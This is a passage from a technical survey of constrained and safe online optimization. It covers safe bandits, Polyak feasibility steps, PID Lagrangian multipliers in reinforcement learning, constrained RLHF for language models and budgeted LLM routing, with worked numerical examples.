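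Hutchinson and colleagues also extend the method to random linear constraints, but they guarantee only that the expected constraint value is at most zero in every round. If the machine's limit is 0.4 or 0.6 at random, this allows a speed of 0.5, which exceeds the limit whenever it is 0.4.

### When safe actions reveal too little

Sridharan and Yoo separate the problem into two tasks that existing algorithms can solve. One algorithm predicts the constraint value of each action from noisy readings. The other minimizes regret over the optimistic sets, without regard to safety. A third component, the mapping, turns each proposed action into one from the pessimistic set. The regret bound is roughly

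(regret of the second algorithm) + κ·(total uncertainty about the constraint at the actions played),

where κ is the largest ratio between the loss the mapping adds and the uncertainty at the action it chooses. A small κ means that whenever caution is costly, the learner also gains information.

For linear constraints, the mapping can shorten actions as before, so κ is of order 1/b. If the losses are also linear, regret is O((d/b)√T log(T/(dδ))) with probability at least 1 − 3δ.

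For other constraints, there may be no mapping with a useful κ. Suppose the machine has only two settings, slow and fast, and knowing the temperature at one doesn't help predict the temperature at the other. The operator knows that slow is safe. Slow produces 0.2 units per round and fast produces 0.5. If fast is also safe, the operator still cannot check this without risking a violation, so the regret is 0.3T. Sridharan and Yoo prove more generally that regret is linear if the learner can get stuck in a safe set that no further measurement allows it to enlarge, and some safe action outside that set is better by a fixed amount.

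A learner that only has to bound the signed violation can play the optimistic proposals directly, without the mapping. For linear constraints, its signed violation is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. The requirement to satisfy the constraint in every round therefore creates the need for safe actions that also provide useful information.

### Exact values and curved constraints

With exact constraint values, the learner needs no confidence region, so no chance of failure remains. Hutchinson and Alizadeh (2024), in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Multi-Point Feedback*, assume that the constraint function's curvature lies between two known positive numbers, M and L. The learner can then use the value and slope at one action to draw two parabolas, one above the function and one below it. Every action where the upper parabola is at most zero is safe.

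For example, suppose the constraint function is x² − 1/4, which puts the limit at 1/2, and the operator knows only that the second derivative is between 1 and 4. At standstill the value is −1/4 and the slope is zero, so speeds up to 0.354 are guaranteed to be safe. Measuring again at 0.354 raises this bound to 0.483, and measuring at 0.483 raises it to 0.4997. The algorithm takes longer to approach the limit because it moves in gradient steps.

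The learner sees only function values, so it plays d + 1 nearby actions per round to estimate the slopes. All of them have to be safe. Its regret bound is

2DG√(d(d/4 + L/M − 1)T) + 1,

or about 3,600 for this machine over a million rounds. A linear constraint has no curvature, so the method does not apply to the machine's original limit.

### Polyak feasibility steps

Hutchinson and Alizadeh (2025), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps*, drop the curvature assumption. Their learner sees the exact value and slope of a fixed constraint at the action it plays and starts at an action with a small margin. Round t then has two steps:

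1. The learner takes a gradient step on the loss, y_t = x_t − η∇_t.
2. It moves y_t to the nearest point where the tangent of g at x_t is at most −γ. It then rescales the result if it lies outside a ball of radius R that contains the feasible set.

The length of the second step follows a rule that Boris Polyak proposed in 1969 for minimizing a function. The margin γ, which earlier removed the long-run total violation, here prevents violations in individual rounds.

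To see why, let r_t be the distance from x_t to the set where g is at most −γ. Suppose all slopes are at most G, and the slope of g is at least ρ wherever g equals −ε, for some ε ≥ γ. One feasibility step multiplies the distance to this set by at most q = √(1 − ρ²/G²), and the gradient step adds at most ηG. Hence

r_{t+1} ≤ q·r_t + ηG.

If r_1 is zero, r_t never exceeds ηG/(1 − q). The constraint value is at most G·r_t − γ, so a margin of γ = ηG²/(1 − q) keeps every action feasible. With γ = ε/√T, the margin adds at most (Gε/ρ)√T to the regret, so the regret stays O(√T).

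For the machine over 10,000 rounds, we write the constraint as max(x − 1/2, −x), which also rules out negative speeds. With ε = 0.2, both the margin and the step are 0.002. Starting from 0.25, the machine reaches 0.498 after 124 rounds and stays there. It never breaks the limit, and its regret is about 36, compared with a guaranteed bound of 280. If ρ were a tenth of G, the steps would be about 200 times smaller and the leading term of the regret bound about 200 times larger.

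If the learner knows no safe action, it can start anywhere in the ball. With half the step size, the constraint then holds from round

1 + (2G²/ρ²)·ln(2GR√T/ε)

onwards. For the machine and a horizon of a million rounds, that means from round 20. This doesn't contradict the impossibility example, because the learner may violate the constraint in the first 19 rounds.

Hutchinson and Alizadeh compared the method with Yu, Neely and Wei's in two dimensions over up to 20,000 rounds. The older method had lower regret but violated the constraint. Tightening its constraint removed most of the violation but raised its regret.

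Zhang (2026), in *Data-Dependent Regret and Polyak Corrections for Constrained Online Convex Optimization*, sharpens the regret bound for the same algorithm. The sum S of the squared loss slopes that actually occur replaces the worst case G²T, and the feasibility steps now reduce the bound according to how far they move the action. In Zhang's experiments, the bound was 38 to 43% lower, although the algorithm's actual regret was of course the same. For the machine, whose loss always has slope 1, the bound falls only from 280 to about 270. (Zhang's starting term is four times as large as the one in the 2025 theorem, because two points in a ball of radius R can be 2R apart.)

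A variant with adaptive steps replaces the main √T term in the bound with √S and does not require knowing how steep the losses can be. But the bound still includes the term GγT/ρ, which comes from the margin. If γ is of order 1/√T, this term is of order √T even when S is small.

### Constraints that change slowly

*Safety in the Face of Adversity* assumes that the constraint function changes by at most Δ at any action from one round to the next. The learner sees each constraint exactly, but only after acting. Its first algorithm chooses x_t to minimize the latest loss among the actions with

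g_{t−1}(x) + Δ ≤ 0.

Since g_t is at most g_{t−1} + Δ, the chosen action satisfies the new constraint too. The learner also needs a safe first action, and the theorem assumes that some action satisfies the constraint by a fixed margin in every round. If Δ were larger than the available slack, no action would pass the test.

For example, if the machine's limit moves by at most 0.001 per round and was 0.5 in the last round, the machine now runs at 0.499. The new limit may be as high as 0.501, so the machine loses at most 0.002 compared with the best action in that round, or at most 20 units over 10,000 rounds.

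The regret bound uses this changing comparator. V_f is the sum over rounds of the largest change in the loss at any action, and V_g is the same sum for the constraint. For strongly convex losses, regret is O(√((V_f + V_g)T)). If Δ stays at 0.001 for every horizon, V_g can grow in proportion to T, which makes the bound linear. The bound is sublinear only if the average change per round in both the losses and the constraints shrinks as the horizon grows.

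The first algorithm solves a constrained problem in every round. The second only minimizes, over X, the loss plus a multiplier times the constraint, and adjusts the multiplier with two different learning rates. It also satisfies every constraint and has sublinear regret.

### Assumptions and regret compared

The table leaves out logarithms and most constants. All the methods also need bounds on slopes and on the size of the action set.

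| Method | Constraint and feedback | What the learner must know | Constraint holds | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and Kalathil | Fixed, linear; noisy values | Safe action with its margin, size of the noise | In every round, with probability 1 − δ | T^{2/3} |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | Fixed, linear; noisy values | The same | In every round, with probability 1 − 2δ | d√T |
| Sridharan and Yoo | Fixed, linear, with linear losses; noisy values | Safe ball of radius b | In every round, with probability 1 − 3δ | (d/b)√T |
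| Hutchinson and Alizadeh, 2024 | Fixed, curved; exact values at d + 1 actions | Safe action with its margin, limits on curvature | In every round | d√T |
| Hutchinson and Alizadeh, 2025 | Fixed, convex; exact value and slope | Safe action with a margin, smallest slope ρ | In every round | √T |
| The same, any start | The same | Smallest slope ρ | After order log T rounds | √T |
| *Safety in the Face of Adversity* | Changes by at most Δ per round; exact function | Safe first action, Δ, a margin in every round | In every round | √((V_f + V_g)T), changing comparator |

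The methods for noisy values all rely on a safe action with a margin. Without one, the limits Aggarwal proves for noisy feedback apply.

### A remaining chance of failure

A guarantee with probability 1 − δ covers the whole run. If a single violation would destroy a machine, setting δ = 0.01 gives it at least a 99% chance of surviving, however long it runs. A bound of order √T on hard violation cannot ensure this. But the guarantee is still consistent with up to 10 failures among 1,000 such machines, and it doesn't limit how large or frequent the violations are in the runs that fail.

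Reducing δ from 0.01 to one in a million widens the noise part of the confidence region by only about 22% in the example above, but it does not protect against a wrong model. Suppose the temperature actually rises by 0.8x + 0.4x², so the highest safe speed is still 1/2. At a speed of 1/4 the rise is 0.225, which a linear model fits with a = 0.9. After 10,000 readings at that speed, the method that explores first allows for a up to 0.912 and sets the speed to 0.548. The machine then exceeds its temperature limit by about 0.06 in each of the remaining 990,000 rounds.

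Continued updating would help in this example, because readings at higher speeds would raise the estimate of a. But the 1 − 2δ guarantee of Hutchinson and colleagues also assumes a linear constraint. Even with exact measurements, safety still depends on the model's assumptions. If the operator assumes the limit moves by at most 0.001 per round but it drops by 0.01, a machine running 0.001 below the old limit exceeds the new one by 0.009.

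## Applications and experiments

Sinha and Vaze, Sarkar and Sinha, and Yuan and Lamperski tested their algorithms on five problems between them. The table shows how they report violation in each.

| Problem | Rounds | Compared with | Violation reported as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud (Sinha and Vaze) | 284,807 | Nothing | Curve over one run |
| Shortest paths (Sarkar and Sinha) | 1,600 | Fixed-horizon algorithm, with and without restarts | Curves, with no totals in the text |
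| Two-dimensional example (Yuan and Lamperski) | Up to 20,000 | Mahdavi and colleagues, Jenatton and colleagues | Totals by horizon, path of the actions in one run |
| Matrix approximation (Yuan and Lamperski) | Up to 20,000 | The same | Totals by horizon |
| Power dispatch (Yuan and Lamperski) | Ten days of five-minute data | The same | Size in every round |

In the two-dimensional example, Jenatton and colleagues' method violated the constraint most of the time, which helped it reach a lower regret, so it would have looked better in a comparison of regret alone. The ranking was less clear on Jenatton and colleagues' matrix problem. Yuan and Lamperski's general method had a larger hard violation there than Jenatton and colleagues' method, although its total violation soon levelled off as the horizon grew. Yuan and Lamperski's version for strongly convex losses was among the best on both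 regret and hard violation.

### A limit on emissions

The power dispatch problem uses real demand data from 24 April to 3 May 2018. Every five minutes, the learner sets the output of three generators. The loss is the cost of generation plus a penalty for missing the demand, and the constraint caps the generators' combined emissions. The earlier algorithms exceeded the limits substantially, while Yuan and Lamperski's exceeded them only slightly in each round. These small violations are an empirical finding, because their T^{−1/6} bound on single violations requires one smooth constraint function and they combined several constraints by taking the maximum.

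Whether a cumulative limit is appropriate here depends on the gas. A tonne of carbon dioxide does practically the same damage today as tomorrow, so the total matters, and emissions below the limit in one hour can offset an excess in another. Sulphur dioxide near a town harms people when its concentration is high, so a limit on the total would only be a proxy for a limit on each hour.

### Card fraud and network routes

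In Sinha and Vaze's fraud experiment, legitimate transactions determine the loss and frauds determine the constraint. The learner is a neural network with 30 inputs and 10 hidden units, which starts from random weights and sees each transaction once. Running the learner with different values of λ gives a curve of detected frauds against false alarms, and the area under this curve is about 0.92, where 1 would be perfect. A false-alarm rate of 5% would still mean about 14,000 false alarms for 492 frauds.

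The total violation of about 350 is close to the 492·ln 2, or 341, that a model would have if it gave every transaction a fraud probability of 1/2. The evidence that the network learned something therefore comes from the detection curve, not from this total.

Sarkar and Sinha's learner chooses routes through a network of 191 nodes and 1,200 links, built from internet measurements and random links. The goal is to minimize delay while keeping cumulative bandwidth above a minimum. In each round, random factors multiply the delays by 0.5 to 1.5 and the bandwidths by 0.8 to 1.2, which is much milder than an adversarial setting. The anytime algorithm had the lowest regret and violation, and the version that restarts with a doubled horizon had the highest.

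Ranking the algorithms by their published violation bounds would give a different order. At 1,600 rounds, the bound is about 1,400·GD for the fixed-horizon algorithm and 25,000·GD for the anytime one, which is more than the maximum possible violation of 1,600·GD. Sarkar and Sinha attribute the anytime algorithm's advantage to a heavier penalty in the early rounds. In the published formulas, its λ_t starts at 1/4, compared with a constant 1/80 for the fixed-horizon algorithm, but is below 1/80 from round 19 onwards.

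### What still holds for neural networks

The bounds on regret and violation do not cover the fraud detector because its loss is not convex. A much better setting of the network's weights may lie in a direction where the loss rises at first.

The link between signed violation and the length of a virtual queue holds without convexity. If the multiplier is α times the queue length, the signed violation is at most the final multiplier divided by α. For example, if α = 0.01 and the multiplier ends at 3, the signed violation is at most 300. An operator can compute this bound after a run, but no theorem guarantees beforehand that the multiplier stays small for a neural network. Hard violation can also be much larger than signed violation if the multiplier oscillates.

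### Oscillating multipliers in reinforcement learning

Such swings are common in practice. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trained simulated robots in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which a robot moves towards a goal and incurs a cost when it touches a hazard. The constraint limits the average cost per episode. With the standard multiplier, the cost overshot the limit or oscillated around it in most of the tasks. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it kept rising until the cost was back at the limit and trailed the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

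Stooke and colleagues borrowed a remedy from control engineering, the PID controller. If Δ is the current average cost minus the limit, I the running balance of past values of Δ and ∂ the latest increase in cost (zero if the cost fell), the multiplier becomes

λ = max(K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂, 0).

The standard method uses only the middle term. The first term responds immediately to a violation, and the last term can respond to a rising cost before it reaches the limit.

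Their analysis also explains why the machine's oscillations never died out. The action and the multiplier behave like a weight on a spring, with the curvature of the loss and constraint acting as friction. The machine's loss and constraint are linear, so they provide no friction, but the first term does. In the earlier run of a million rounds, adding twice the current constraint value to the price (K_P = 2) reduces the hard violation from about 159,000 to 1,000. The machine then approaches its limit from above without crossing it, although it still exceeds the limit by more than 0.05 for about 3,900 rounds.

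The robot experiments show the same pattern. Raising K_I alone made the swings shorter and smaller, but at high values the penalty jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most oscillations in one of the harder tasks shrank to the noise level when K_I was above 10⁻⁴, and rewards stayed high up to a K_I of about 10⁻¹. In four tasks, with four runs per setting, adding the K_P term reduced total violation over a wide range of K_I.

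Stooke and colleagues show both the cost curves and the total hard violation over training updates, but they prove no bound on this total. A safe episode can still offset an unsafe one within the same average.

Later experiments suggest that PID multipliers need careful tuning. *LOCU* (2026) tests them on a task with several constraints, where only a narrow range of settings, such as K_I = 10⁻³, kept the costs fairly steady near their limits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, add an estimate of the disturbances that drive the cost away from its target. They report best-case reductions of 74% in the number of violations and 89% in their size.

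The method deliberately permits some early violation by lowering the target gradually from the initial cost to the real limit. If the cost starts at 50 above the limit and is not changing, and the target falls at a rate of c = 0.01 per update, the schedule permits a total excess of 2 × 50/0.01 = 10,000. The paper's theorem shows that the new method estimates disturbances more accurately than the standard multiplier in a simplified model of training, but the theorem does not bound the total violation.

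Another approach adds a quadratic penalty on violations. Plots in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) show that the multiplier and the average positive violation swing less during training with such a penalty. The full method took 2.7 times as long to train in Safety Gym as a standard multiplier method. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a quadratic penalty to a harder problem, in which a neural network sets a separate multiplier for every state. Separate multipliers bring the constraint closer to a requirement on each state, but the additional network worsens the oscillations.

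### Language models trained under an average limit

Developers often fine-tune language models on people's comparisons of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) adds a constraint to this method. One model scores how helpful an answer is, and another, the cost model, scores how harmful it is. Training maximizes average helpfulness while keeping average harmfulness below a threshold. The averages are over the prompts and the answers the language model generates. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating a multiplier. A moving average of recent cost scores serves as the estimate of current harmfulness.

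Here the constraint limits the average cost, though the goal is for every answer to be safe. Suppose an answer counts as safe when its cost is zero or less, and the threshold for the average is also zero. Nine answers with a cost of −1 can then offset one with a cost of +9, so the constraint holds even though one answer in ten is harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". The same cancellation makes signed violation smaller than hard violation.

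Even if the theorems applied, a bound on total violation during training would be of limited use, because it would describe the average over all versions of the model, and users get only the last one. In a convex problem, averaging the versions' weights would give a nearly feasible model, but this is not guaranteed for neural networks. The cost scores can also be systematically wrong. If the cost model rates a certain kind of harmful answer as safe, more samples will repeat the error rather than average it out.

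*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also process images, again using a moving average of the cost. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a small test on Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters. The test caps the multiplier at a fixed value and uses separate data to track an estimate of the combined objective, which is helpfulness minus harmfulness weighted by the multiplier. This objective can level off while the average harmfulness is still above its threshold. The cap can also be too low, as in the machine example, where any cap below 1 would leave the machine at full speed.

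Other researchers change the constraint or how it is enforced. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. As in the convex case, the penalty must be large enough, but developers have no simple way to find the right size for a language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two methods by Chittepu and colleagues that replace the limit on average cost. One requires the safety condition to hold with high confidence, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs. That paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances helpfulness against harmfulness while the model generates an answer.

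A high-confidence guarantee accounts for uncertainty in the estimate, but it does not by itself make every answer safe. If the guarantee covers only the average cost, harmless answers can still offset harmful ones.

### Choosing language models under a spending cap

A cumulative constraint suits spending better, because money saved on one query can be spent on another. A router that sends each query to one of several language models can observe the cost directly after the call instead of relying on a learned score.

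*Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs* (2025) limits the expected average cost per query, but allows an excess that shrinks to zero as the number of queries grows. It uses this limit instead of a hard budget to give long-running systems flexibility. The paper shows that the expected overspending is at most on the order of the regret, since the same kind of estimation error affects both. The router must also keep each model's share of the load within a cap in every round.

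The paper calls the average limit asymptotically equivalent to a hard one. For T = 1,000,000 queries with an average allowance of one cent per query, the budget is $10,000. Overspending by √T cents, ignoring constants, adds $10. A customer billed monthly could pay the extra $10, but a prepaid account with exactly $10,000 would run out before the last query.

In *ParetoBandit* (2026), a multiplier starts at zero and rises when a moving average of spending exceeds the budget, which makes expensive models less attractive. A separate per-request limit excludes models that cost too much, which prevents extreme expenses that might not show up in the average. The multiplier is capped, and while it is at the cap, further overspending does not raise it, so its final value no longer bounds total overspending.

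*SeqRoute* (2026) avoids the multiplier by giving the router the remaining budget as an input. The router chooses between an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model that costs ten times as much per token. The formal constraint limits a session's expected cost, but the session also ends when its budget runs out, so an expensive session cannot continue by using savings from other sessions.

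*Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026) applies the budget directly to the money spent in each run, as in bandits with knapsacks. The cost of a call depends on the length of the answer, which is known only after the call, so the router stops after the call that crosses the budget. With a budget of $100 and calls that cost at most $2 each, total spending stays below $102.
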